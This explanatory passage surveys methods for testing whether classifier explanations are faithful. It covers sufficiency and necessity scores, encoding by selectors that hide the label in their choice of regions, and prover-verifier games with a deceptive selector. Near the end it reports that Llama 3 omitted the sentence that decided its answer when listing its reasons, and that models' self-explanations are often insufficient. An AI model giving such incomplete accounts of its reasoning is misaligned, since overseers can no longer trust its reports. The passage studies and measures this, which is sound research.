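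An auditor who suspects that the classifier doesn't use the foot can test this more directly. The auditor pastes the foot into photographs that the classifier doesn't label "bird", runs the classifier again, and then does the same with a beak. If the beak often produces the label and the foot never does, the foot probably isn't failing because the pasted images look strange, since both sets are strange in the same way. A foot that matters only in combination with a wing could also fail this test, so some of the photographs should show birds with their wings visible and their beaks hidden.

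People's preferences don't determine which completions to use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found one kind of Shapley value the clearest. That kind draws every hidden feature separately, which breaks even more correlations. The analysts' preference is a reason to expect people to understand this kind of Shapley value, but it isn't evidence that it is faithful.

### Labels that need no evidence

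A region can also score well because the classifier would have given the label anyway. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) found this with a model that detects personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. People had highlighted the words that formed each attack, so harmless comments had few or no highlighted words. The model answered "no attack" even for an empty comment, so one harmless comment had a sufficiency score of 0.971 out of 1 with no words revealed.

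Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much of the confidence the revealed set recovers, compared with an empty input. Let $c(x)$ be the confidence in the original label for the whole input, $c_S$ the confidence when only $S$ is revealed, and $c_\emptyset$ the confidence with nothing revealed. If $c_S$ lies between the other two, their corrected score is

$$\frac{c_S - c_\emptyset}{c(x) - c_\emptyset}$$

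Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.95 for a whole photograph and 0.90 for a revealed region. The gap is only 0.05, but how good that is depends on the confidence with nothing revealed. The corrected score divides the confidence gained by revealing the region by the confidence gained by revealing the whole photograph. If the confidence with nothing revealed is 0.10, the score is 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94, but if that confidence is 0.85, the score is only 0.05/0.10, or 0.50. With this correction, the highlighted words in harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty comment.

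Image classifiers with few labels are especially likely to have this problem. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* describes a classifier that detects bleeding in brain scans and gives a score of about 0.64 to the average of its training images. If the cut-off for "bleeding" is 0.5, revealing none of the image is already enough for that label when the average image fills in the hidden parts. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, a blank image is much less likely to get the label we are testing, but checking takes only one run of the classifier.

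The corrected score becomes unstable when the classifier gives the whole image and the empty one nearly the same confidence. If these confidences are 0.95 and 0.94, a change of 0.01 in the region's confidence can move the score from 0 to 1. There is then almost no difference in confidence for the region to explain, so reporting the three confidences would be more informative.

### Doing better than random regions

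A revealed set can score higher than an empty one just because it is large, so it should also score higher than random sets of the same size. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) applies this test to explanations of language models. In its example, a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive. Its confidence is 72% when it receives only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 50% when it receives nothing. The two words therefore recover 22 of the 28 percentage points between no input and the full phrase, or 79%.

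They then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of words. If the highlighted words beat 46 of these sets, the win rate is 92%, which isn't quite conclusive for one text. Four random sets do at least as well, so the p-value is (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or about 0.10. To get below 0.05, the highlighted words would have to beat at least 49 of the 50.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English tasks, with two attribution methods. When they deleted the words outside the explanation, the average win rate against random words was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations. In half of these 18, it was within five percentage points of 50%, so the explanations were about as good as random words. Most of the 18 used a gradient-based method, which often highlighted unimportant words at the start of a sentence.

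The choice of fill mattered here too. For one model, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, deleting the other words gave a win rate of 86.4%, but replacing them with text from other examples gave only 42.6%. For another model on the same task, both tests gave about 77%, which is much stronger evidence.

For images, the random sets should match the revealed region in shape as well as size, since scattered pixels and a solid block affect a classifier differently. A simple way to do this is to slide the same outline to other places in the photograph. But if the completions are realistic, neither this comparison nor the one with the empty set will show that the classifier ignores the foot. The foot predicts a beak better than most other patches do, so it would still score much higher.

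### What the rest of the input contributes

A sufficiency score also depends on the part that we hide. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give the example of a film review in which people had highlighted "the greatest family-oriented". A model was more confident that the review was positive when it saw only these words than when it saw the whole text, so the other words must have lowered its confidence. The score compares the model's confidence on the highlighted words with its confidence on the whole text, so changing only the surrounding words can change the score.

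Kamp and colleagues therefore prefer to call the drop in confidence "contextual impact". They calculated it for four language models on six text datasets with human highlights. BERT's confidence generally fell when it was given only the highlighted words, while ModernBERT's generally rose. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the difference might come from how the models handle missing context.

They also trained models to pay more attention to the highlighted words and measured whether classification improved. Good sufficiency scores didn't predict which highlights would help. This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because a word can be important to an existing model without being useful for training a new one. But it suggests that we shouldn't treat sufficiency as a general measure of how informative a region is.

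Comparing scores between models is risky for a similar reason. Carton and colleagues found that, in five of six collections, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, their most accurate model, than for two much simpler models. RoBERTa may have scored lower because it used more of the text, so its lower score doesn't establish that it had worse reasons for its labels.

### Evidence that a sufficient region leaves out

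Even if the classifier does use the revealed region, it may use other regions as well. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam study this by combining sufficiency and necessity in one measure. Let $c_S$ now be the average confidence over completions of $S$, and $c_{\bar S}$ the average when we hide $S$ and reveal everything else. The two gaps are

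$$\text{suf}(S) = |c(x) - c_S|, \qquad \text{nec}(S) = |c_{\bar S} - c_\emptyset|$$

A set is sufficient if the first gap is at most some tolerance $\epsilon$, and necessary if the second gap is. This definition of necessity is demanding because hiding the set has to bring the confidence to within $\epsilon$ of what it would be with nothing revealed. A small drop in confidence, or even a changed label, may not be enough.

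Their search looks for a small set that minimizes a weighted average of the gaps:

$$\alpha\,\text{suf}(S) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{nec}(S)$$

Only sufficiency matters at $\alpha = 1$, and only necessity matters at $\alpha = 0$. Values in between favour sets that are both sufficient and necessary. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the weighted average of the two gaps is 0.03, neither gap can be larger than 0.06.

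The best set can change a lot as $\alpha$ changes. In one experiment, a model used ten facts about each person, such as age and education, to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000. The best set of three facts kept changing as the search gave more weight to sufficiency. So there may be no single set of important features, even for one model and one person.

Bharti and colleagues also prove when a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap. The earlier argument about labels also works for confidence. If the sets didn't overlap, and the sufficient one stayed sufficient whatever else we revealed, hiding the necessary one would leave the confidence within $\epsilon$ of the original. But it would also have to be within $\epsilon$ of the confidence with nothing revealed. Both can be true only if

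$$|c(x) - c_\emptyset| \le 2\epsilon$$

If the difference is more than twice the tolerance, the sets must share at least one feature. For example, if a classifier's confidence is 0.94 on a brain scan and 0.64 with nothing revealed, the difference is 0.30, so the sets must overlap for any tolerance below 0.15. The result also holds if the necessary set stays necessary when we enlarge it, even if the sufficient set doesn't stay sufficient. If both sets keep their properties, combining them gives a set that is both sufficient and necessary, and the overlap makes it smaller than their sizes added together. As before, we can rarely check these conditions for a photograph.

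#### Brain scans and smiles

The brain scan experiment shows that a sufficient region can miss some of the bleeding. Bharti and colleagues used 20 scans that the classifier had labelled as showing bleeding, and filled the hidden pixels with the average training image. In the examples they show, the sufficient region covered one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, while the necessary region covered at least part of every area. One patient had bleeding on both sides of the front of the brain, but the sufficient region included only the left side. Hiding the bleeding on both sides brought the confidence back to about 0.64.

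A doctor who assumed the sufficient region showed everything the classifier had detected would miss the bleeding on the right. The region's high score would still be correct, because the left side alone was enough for the label. Bharti and colleagues also tested four existing attribution methods. Several found sufficient sets, but none found necessary ones.

They ran a second experiment on photographs of celebrities, with a classifier that detects smiles with about 94% accuracy. The sufficient region was just the smiling mouth. When they kept the mouth and generated the rest of the face, the classifier still detected a smile. But it also detected one when they kept everything except the mouth, because the generator consistently drew another smile. The necessary region included the mouth and, mainly, the dimples and eyes. When they hid this whole region, only half of the generated faces had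 a smile.

Bharti and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the mouth isn't the only important feature. However, the classifier might ignore the eyes and dimples completely. The generator could draw a smiling mouth to match them, and the classifier could then respond to that mouth. This is the same problem as in the ignored foot example, but in a necessity test. To find out whether the classifier uses the eyes, we could paste a neutral mouth into a smiling face and see whether changing the eyes affects the classifier's answer.

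The brain scan experiment doesn't have this problem, because its fill, the average image, doesn't change with what is visible. But the experiment uses only this fill, so the results may partly reflect how the classifier responds to blurry patches.

### When the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that different measures can disagree on the best explanation, so adding other measures to sufficiency may not settle which one is best. Their example has four features, which we can think of as a bird's head, wing, tail and feet. The classifier's confidence in "bird" is 1 when all four are revealed, and revealing another part never lowers it. Three explanations each highlight two parts.

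| Highlighted parts | Confidence with only these visible | Confidence with these hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wing and tail | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Tail and feet | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Head and wing | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The wing and tail score highest on sufficiency, because revealing only that pair keeps the most confidence. The tail and feet score highest on comprehensiveness, the measure of necessity from *ERASER*, because hiding that pair lowers confidence the most. A third measure, explanation infidelity, compares the numbers in an attribution map with the drops in confidence when we change the image. If we hide one part at a time, the drops are 0.60 for the head, 0.15 for the wing, 0.10 for the tail and 0.05 for the feet. A map with exactly these numbers is perfect by this measure, but its top two parts, the head and wing, are the lowest-scoring pair on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

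The example proves such reversals are possible but doesn't show how common they are. None of the three explanations preserves the label well, since the confidence is at most 0.35 when only the highlighted parts are visible. An auditor who required a confidence of at least 0.5 would reject all three.

Shanklin and colleagues think an explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model. But a highlighted region is an ambiguous claim, since it could mean that the label depends on the region or that the region is enough for the label. They therefore don't think that one of the measures must be the correct one. Before we can test the explanation, we have to decide which changed inputs to compare with the original, what result would count in its favour, and how to combine the results.

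They argue that how people will use the explanation can justify these choices. Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses someone credit. The notice must give the main reasons for the decision, and official guidance says these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This would rule out naming a factor that the model ignores, even if that factor predicts the decision very well. A score based on realistic completions would therefore be poor evidence that a notice meets the requirement.

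Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in predicted risk among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The guidance includes a similar comparison as an example. A reference near the threshold also helps applicants see where they fell short. In their illustration, the Wells Fargo researchers instead used a profile well above the threshold for typical applicants, with each factor at a favourable 75th percentile.

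A notice that lists the factors with the largest Shapley values can leave out the ones that would lower the score most if corrected. Suppose a short credit history and high card balances together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 points equally, so the first two factors get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the card balances in the applicant's file were wrong, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check them.

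Testing one factor at a time would fix this case but fail in another. If either a short history or high balances alone were enough to add the 4 points, correcting only one would change nothing, so neither would appear important. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how notices should treat such combinations.

An auditor who wants to know whether a ruler can produce the label "cancer" without a lesion needs a sufficiency test. Finding every region that contributed to a diagnosis requires something closer to Bharti and colleagues' necessary sets. Even for the same classifier and image, a high sufficiency score would be good evidence that the ruler can produce the label but weak evidence that every contributing region has been found.

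### Sufficient for one collection but not another

The result also depends on which inputs the classifier is likely to receive. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) proves this for explanations of any kind, including written ones, when inputs that fit the same explanation can get different outputs. Such an explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

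In the earlier example, the wing scored 0.75 under one distribution of completions and 0.96 under another. The score of the ignored foot can vary even more. It is 1 in a collection where every bird with this foot shows its beak to the camera, and 0.5 in one where half of these birds face away.

The theorem applies to an explanation unless every input that fits it gets the same output. For a revealed set, this exception is the strict definition of sufficiency. The beak meets that definition for a classifier that responds only to beaks, whatever collection of images we choose. If a region doesn't meet it, we have to state the distribution of completions whenever we call the region "sufficient". A more accurate generator doesn't remove this dependence, because someone still has to choose which collection of images it should imitate.

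Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on language models. They asked a model to explain an answer and then to write other inputs that would fit the explanation. If the explanation is sufficient, the model should give the same answer for those inputs. The test favours the model because it writes the inputs itself, but the explanations were still generally insufficient. Larger and more accurate models did little better.

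Other work on language models supports some of the same cautions. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, found that much shorter explanations often remained sufficient, so a high score doesn't mean that every part of an explanation is needed. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) reports that the three factors language models named as most important to their answers didn't reliably match the three strongest ones, whether the test kept only one factor at a time or removed it.

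## Can the choice of regions give away the label by itself?

Suppose a network looks at photographs of cats and dogs and reveals one patch of each. All the photographs have a plain white border, so their corner patches are blank. The network reveals the top-left corner if the photograph shows a cat and the bottom-right corner if it shows a dog. We then train a second network to name the animal from the revealed patch. It soon learns that a patch in the top left means "cat" and one in the bottom right means "dog", so it labels every image correctly even though the patches are blank.

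The first network is a selector, and the second evaluates the selector's choices. All the information behind the second network's perfect score came from which patch the selector chose, so the score doesn't show that the patches themselves are enough for the label, even though it seems to. Researchers call this fault "encoding".

If cats and dogs are equally common, the two relevant probabilities are

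$$\Pr[\text{cat} \mid \text{top left is blank}] = 0.5$$

$$\Pr[\text{cat} \mid \text{top left is blank and the selector chose it}] = 1$$

A sufficiency score should depend on the probability of the label given what the patch shows, but the judge has learned the probability given that the patch was also chosen. Sampling completions avoids this mistake because the generator receives only the patch and its position, not the reason it was chosen. About half of the completions of a blank corner would show dogs, so the corner would score about 0.5.

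The risk arises when we train a new judge on the selector's choices, as Carter and colleagues did when they trained new classifiers on the chosen 5% of pixels. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives an example from text, in which a selector reveals a full stop when the answer is positive and a comma when it is negative.

### Selectors and judges that train together

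Such a code can develop during training without anyone designing it. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, a selector that reveals a fixed number of patches in each image. Training aims to maximize the mutual information between the revealed patches and the output of the classifier being explained, meaning how much seeing the patches reduces uncertainty about the output. We can't calculate this directly for a complex classifier, so a judge learns to predict the classifier's output from the revealed patches while the selector learns which patches help the judge most. After training, L2X explains an image in one pass, whereas LIME needs thousands of runs of the classifier.

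One test of L2X used a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.7% accuracy. L2X revealed 4 of the 49 patches in each image. With the rest set to zero, the classifier kept its original label for 95.8% of the images. This figure comes from the original classifier, which could not have learned a code from L2X's choices, so it measures ordinary sufficiency with a fixed fill.

But nothing in L2X's training discourages encoding the label in the choice of patches. There are 211,876 ways to choose 4 patches out of 49, and a code that distinguishes two digits needs only two of these combinations.

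Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that a selector does learn to encode the label in its choice of pixels. When they limited L2X to a single pixel per image and used all ten digits, the judge trained alongside it still classified 96.0% of images correctly. One pixel's brightness isn't enough to distinguish ten digits, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position.

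They also proved that the training rewards this. If the image determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as labels, and training penalizes each revealed pixel, then the best solution reveals at most one pixel per image. The selector classifies the image itself and signals each label with a different pixel, though it can signal one label by revealing nothing. If the image leaves some doubt about the label, different combinations of pixels can signal different degrees of confidence.

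A better judge would not learn to infer the label from which pixels are visible. Jethani and colleagues train their judge, EVAL-X, on images in which a coin flip decides whether each pixel is visible. The coin flips don't depend on the image, so the judge can learn only from the contents of the visible pixels. With perfect training, its output would be the probability of each label given those contents. They used the true labels here, but an auditor who wants to explain a classifier could train the judge on the classifier's labels instead.

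The paper that introduced REAL-X compared it with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, which all train the selector and judge together. REAL-X instead trains its selector against a judge that has learned from random masks.

| Selector, on handwritten digits | Accuracy of its own judge | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
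| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X did little better than guessing, which would give about 10% accuracy. REAL-X also lost seven percentage points, although its own judge and EVAL-X had both learned from random masks. REAL-X's selector may have exploited quirks of the judge it trained with, so a moderate drop doesn't prove encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* uses a drop of 10% as the cut-off.

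EVAL-X may also score very small revealed sets too low. A digit image has 784 pixels, and the coin flips leave about 392 of them visible, so the judge is almost never trained on an image with only one visible pixel. This hardly matters for L2X, because no judge could classify digits well from one pixel, but it could matter for a small region that is informative.

A second experiment used 5,600 chest X-rays that were either normal or showed an enlarged heart. L2X's own judge was 75.0% accurate, close to the 78.0% of a network given the whole image, but EVAL-X was only 54.0% accurate on the same regions. Two radiologists then ranked the four selectors on 50 X-rays by whether their chosen regions contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

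### Revealing the evidence but not the reason for choosing it

Some codes are harder to spot because the revealed regions do contain relevant evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain who have a troponin test, which is a blood test for heart damage. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to whether the patient will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can reveal the scan when the result is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal, without ever revealing the result itself. The judge can infer the result from the selector's choice, but a person reading the explanation wouldn't know that troponin mattered.

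In tests on artificial data, one feature determined which of the others affected the label. REAL-X always revealed that feature, while L2X revealed it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave a general definition that covers both this case and the blank patches. Let $x_S$ be the contents of the revealed set and $E_S$ equal 1 if the selector chooses that set. An explanation encodes if, for revealed sets that occur with more than zero probability,

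$$\Pr[y \mid x_S,\, E_S = 1] \ne \Pr[y \mid x_S]$$

Here $y$ can be the true label or the classifier's label, depending on which one we want to explain. A selector that reveals the same patch in every image can't encode, because its choice never varies. It may still be a poor selector if that patch is often uninformative.

Their main mathematical example has three yes-or-no features, which we can treat as the troponin result, the heart scan and the X-ray. Each is abnormal with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If troponin is abnormal, the label agrees with the heart scan 90% of the time, and otherwise it agrees with the X-ray 90% of the time.

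Suppose the selector reveals only an abnormal heart scan. If we know only the contents of the scan, there is a 50% chance that it was the relevant test, so the probability of the label "high risk" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If we also know that the selector reveals only the relevant test, the probability is 0.9. Because these probabilities differ, the explanation encodes, even though the scan is informative by itself.

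### Which scores detect encoding?

Puli and colleagues call a score a weak detector of encoding if no explanation that encodes can reach the best possible value. They call it a strong detector if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does.

ROAR, the benchmark that removes the highlighted features and retrains a classifier, fails even the weak test. In the medical example, removing the relevant test leaves the troponin result and the irrelevant test, which together give no information about the label. ROAR therefore gives the encoding explanation a perfect score, although that explanation never revealed the troponin result. Puli and colleagues prove that FRESH, a score for text, fails in the same way.

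EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. Its score is the average log probability that the judge gives to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better. An explanation that reveals both the troponin result and the relevant test scores −0.33, the best possible. If we allow only one feature, the encoding explanation scores −0.44 and the non-encoding explanation that always reveals the troponin result scores −0.69, so an auditor who picked the highest score would choose the encoding explanation.

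This is a practical problem because explanations usually have to be small. It also affects sufficiency scores based on completions, since they use the same probability as EVAL-X. The position of a blank patch won't raise these scores, but a region that leaves out the reason it was selected can still score higher than other regions.

To fix this, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for encoding. Their score, STRIPE-X, is

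$$\text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[I(E_S;\, y \mid x_S)\right]$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much we learn about the label from the selector's choice of this set, once we know the set's contents. It is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. In the medical example it is about 0.10. With $\alpha = 20$, the value used in the experiments, the encoding explanation's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.48, far below the constant explanation's −0.69.

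They prove that for any pair of explanations, one that encodes and one that doesn't, a large enough penalty weight $\alpha$ ranks the non-encoding one higher. The $\alpha$ needed depends on the pair, and may be very large if the encoding is very slight. A large $\alpha$ also magnifies any error in estimating the mutual information, and that estimate requires training another network.

The images used to test the scores had four patches. The two on the left were coloured, and each of the two on the right was a photograph of a cat or a dog. If the top-left patch was blue, the label came from the upper photograph, and if it was red, from the lower one.

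| What the explanation reveals | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the relevant photograph | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the relevant photograph | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| One patch, chosen to suggest the likely label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| One of two patches, whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

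Higher scores are better in every column. Only STRIPE-X ranks both explanations that don't encode above all three that do. It also provides a simple threshold. If the estimates are right, an explanation that doesn't encode scores at least −0.69, the score for assigning each animal a probability of 0.5.

Puli and colleagues then ran REAL-X on these images with a limit of one revealed patch. It revealed the relevant photograph every time and never the colour, so its choice of patch still encoded information about the label, even though REAL-X was designed to prevent this. Training against a judge that has learned no code means the selector no longer scores better by revealing blank patches. Under a strict size limit, however, it still scores better by revealing the photograph and leaving out the colour.

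Language models can do the same when they explain their answers. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. Some reviews ended by saying that the two adjectives should be swapped. They asked Llama 3 for the film's rating and for all the words it had used to decide the rating. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Llama 3's STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

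### Adding a deceptive selector

Another approach is to make codes fail during training. Suppose we want to distinguish photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. A selector and judge could develop a code in which the selector reveals sea for boats and sky for islands. Now we add a second selector that is rewarded when the judge gives the wrong label. It can reveal the sky in a photograph of a boat, and the judge will label it "island".

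If the judge can also answer "don't know", its best response is to do so whenever it sees only sea or sky. The helpful selector then has to reveal something that the deceptive one can't find in images of the other class, such as part of the boat.

Shiyu Chang and colleagues proposed a deceptive selector for this purpose in 2019. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2024), Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues turned the idea into a measurable guarantee for two-class problems. They call the helpful selector Merlin, the deceptive one Morgana and the judge Arthur, after a type of mathematical proof in which a verifier checks evidence from a source it can't trust.

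Completeness and soundness measure the game's outcome on test images. Completeness is the probability that the judge gives the correct label when it receives the helpful selector's region. Soundness is the probability that the judge avoids the wrong label, by answering correctly or abstaining, when it receives the deceptive selector's region. Let $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ be the corresponding error rates, each taken from the class where it is higher.

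The guarantee is about precision. We take the helpful selector's region from one image, look at all the images that contain the same region, and find the share with the same true label. Precision is the average of this share over all images. If the two classes are equally common, completely uninformative regions have a precision of 0.5. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

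Here $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one, and $\alpha$ compares how often the deceptive and helpful selectors succeed on images where both could use the same regions. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the penalty in STRIPE-X. The term $\kappa$ is the "asymmetric feature correlation".

If both error rates are 5% and $B$, $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are all 1, the precision is at least 0.90. With two equally common classes, the true label carries one bit of information, and a precision of 0.90 means that the regions provide at least 0.53 bits of it on average. We can measure both error rates by running the game on test images, so we don't need a generative model of photographs.

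The guarantee depends heavily on $\kappa$, though. With the same error rates, the lower limit on precision falls to 0.61 if $\kappa$ is 10 and to 0.11 if it is 100, and a limit below 0.5 is uninformative.

#### When uninformative regions pass the test

An example from Wäldchen and colleagues shows what a large $\kappa$ means. One class contains six images that each show a different fish, and one image that shows six different fruits. The other class contains six images that each show a different one of those fruits, and one image that shows all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish doesn't help identify the class, and its precision is 0.5.

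The helpful selector can still reveal a fish to signal the first class and a fruit to signal the second. This works for 12 of the 14 images and fails for the two crowded ones, which are also the only images where the deceptive selector can succeed. Completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or about 86%, although no single region is informative. Here $\kappa$ is 6. With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six of each, completeness and soundness would both be 99%, and the precision would still be 0.5.

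The trick works because the fish are spread over many images in one class and concentrated in a single image in the other. If we drop the two crowded images, a fish always indicates the first class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a similar result in general. If the game's error rate is small against the best possible deceptive selector, the regions completely determine the label on a large part of the dataset.

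Nobody knows how to calculate $\kappa$ for a collection of photographs. It can't exceed the largest number of possible regions in one image, but that number is enormous if any set of pixels can be a region.

Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, argues that a selector and judge would struggle to exploit $\kappa$ even if it were large. He proves that finding the least informative regions that still achieve given levels of completeness and soundness is NP-hard, and that even approximating them is hard under a further assumption. But these are worst-case results, and he points out that classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet neural networks can still do it.

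The other unknown, $\alpha$, depends on who runs the test. A deceptive selector that is half as successful as the helpful one has the same effect on the limit as doubling $\kappa$. An auditor with a weak deceptive selector would measure good soundness and reach the wrong conclusion, so the auditor needs at least as much computing power as whoever trained the helpful selector.

#### Experiments with the game

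Wäldchen and colleagues tested the guarantee on pairs of handwritten digits, where small regions recur often enough to measure precision directly. For one image of a 4, they found 13 images that contained the revealed pixels, and all of them were 4s. When they assumed that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ were small, the theoretical lower bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for large regions but far too low for very small ones.

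They also tried to make the method hide discrimination. They used census records to train a judge to accept only men, with one of 12 features revealed for each person, and penalized the helpful selector for revealing the person's sex. Without a deceptive selector, the helpful selector revealed "education" for men and "working hours" for women, and the judge learned to tell the sexes apart by which feature was revealed. When they required soundness of at least 90%, the selector went back to revealing sex. When they increased the penalty, it stopped revealing sex, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the judge was no longer discriminating.

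They had removed marital status and relationship from the records because both are strongly correlated with sex. The selector could otherwise have used those features to communicate sex without a code. The game can make the selector reveal informative features, but people still have to decide whether using them is discrimination.

The digits and census records are small problems, and the game works poorly on larger photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to score each image against a fixed list of words. The selectors then reveal 32 of these scores to the judge.

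| Images | Ordinary classifier (ResNet-50) | Game with pixels | Game with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% | 67.0% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% | 75.4% |

These figures are accuracy for the ordinary classifier and completeness for the two games. COCOLogic consists of photographs whose labels depend on combinations of objects. Soundness was above 96% in every case, including the game with pixels on CIFAR-100, where the judge was right only 15.3% of the time. Soundness means little without completeness, because a judge that always abstained would have perfect soundness.

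The concept version lacks part of what we want from a sufficiency test, because CLIP computes every concept score from the whole image. The 32 scores don't correspond to particular regions, and hiding the rest of the photograph could change them. Turan and colleagues also don't calculate the guaranteed limit on precision, and treat the theory as a motivation for the method. They acknowledge that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ can't in general be estimated from data, and that precision is hard to measure for CLIP's scores because the same combination of 32 values rarely recurs.

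A deceptive selector also doesn't stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue that predicts the label in the training images. Turan and colleagues tested this with computer-drawn scenes in which, for example, grey cubes were associated with one class during training but not in the test. Accuracy fell from 99.4% on scenes with such cues to 94.2% on scenes without them. When about 1% of training scenes lacked the cues, accuracy on test scenes without them rose to 97.1%, compared with 94.8% for a similar concept classifier trained without the game.

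### Classifiers that see only the selected region

In the concept game, the judge is the classifier, so the explanation shows everything the classifier received. Other recent designs do the same with pixels. People usually worry that a classifier used something outside the region an explanation highlights, and these designs seem to rule that out.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) trains one network to produce a soft mask and another to classify the masked image. The hidden part is replaced with random noise that has the same average and spread of pixel values as the whole image. The classifier also learns to label intact images, and training encourages its internal representation of the masked image to match that of the intact one.

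On ImageNet, accuracy was 68.0% with masked images and 69.8% with intact ones, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, from 75.5% for the ordinary network to 67.0% with masked images. The masks kept about half of each image on average, counting a half-visible pixel as half a pixel.

Formby and colleagues write that the masks provide "a direct guarantee about the information available to the classifier". This is correct in that the classifier computes its answer only from the masked image. But the network that draws the mask sees the entire photograph and trains together with the classifier, as in L2X. That network could recognise the animal and encode the answer in the mask's shape or shades of grey. The noise also reveals a little about the hidden part, because its brightness depends on the whole photograph.

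Training makes a code less likely because the classifier also has to work on intact images, where no mask can help it, and because a penalty discourages intricate masks. These measures don't rule a code out, and Formby and colleagues report no test for one. They suggest that getting the same label for the masked and intact images is strong causal evidence that the region is enough for the decision. But a network that signalled the right answer through the mask would produce the same agreement.

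A simple check is to put the mask from a cat photograph on a dog photograph. If the classifier often labels the result "cat", the mask itself is revealing the label. An auditor could also train a separate judge on random masks, as in EVAL-X, and measure how much its accuracy drops on the chosen regions.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, make the link between explanation and answer even more direct. Their networks, called PiNets, give each pixel $z_i$ a weight $\pi_i(x)$ and add up the results:

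$$\text{score} = a + b\sum_i \pi_i(x)\, z_i$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the same for every image. The weights are the explanation, and anyone can recompute the score from them. Lobet and Chiaromonte call such an explanation "aligned" because it produces the answer rather than being constructed afterwards to justify it.

But a network computes the weights from the whole image, so it can classify the image first and then set weights that produce the score for that label. Suppose every pixel has a brightness of 1 and the network has detected a triangle. Putting a weight of 1 on three pixels gives the same score whether they are in the triangle or the background.

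This happened in one experiment, where the task was to detect triangles in simple drawings. One version of the network used a very basic component to produce the weights. Its answers were highly accurate and its maps were perfectly aligned, but the maps located the triangles hardly better than chance.

A component designed to preserve the layout of the image gave much better maps, with similar accuracy. Showing the network the correct maps for 25 training images, about 3% of the total, improved the maps further. These changes make it harder for the network to put the weights in the wrong places, but don't rule it out.

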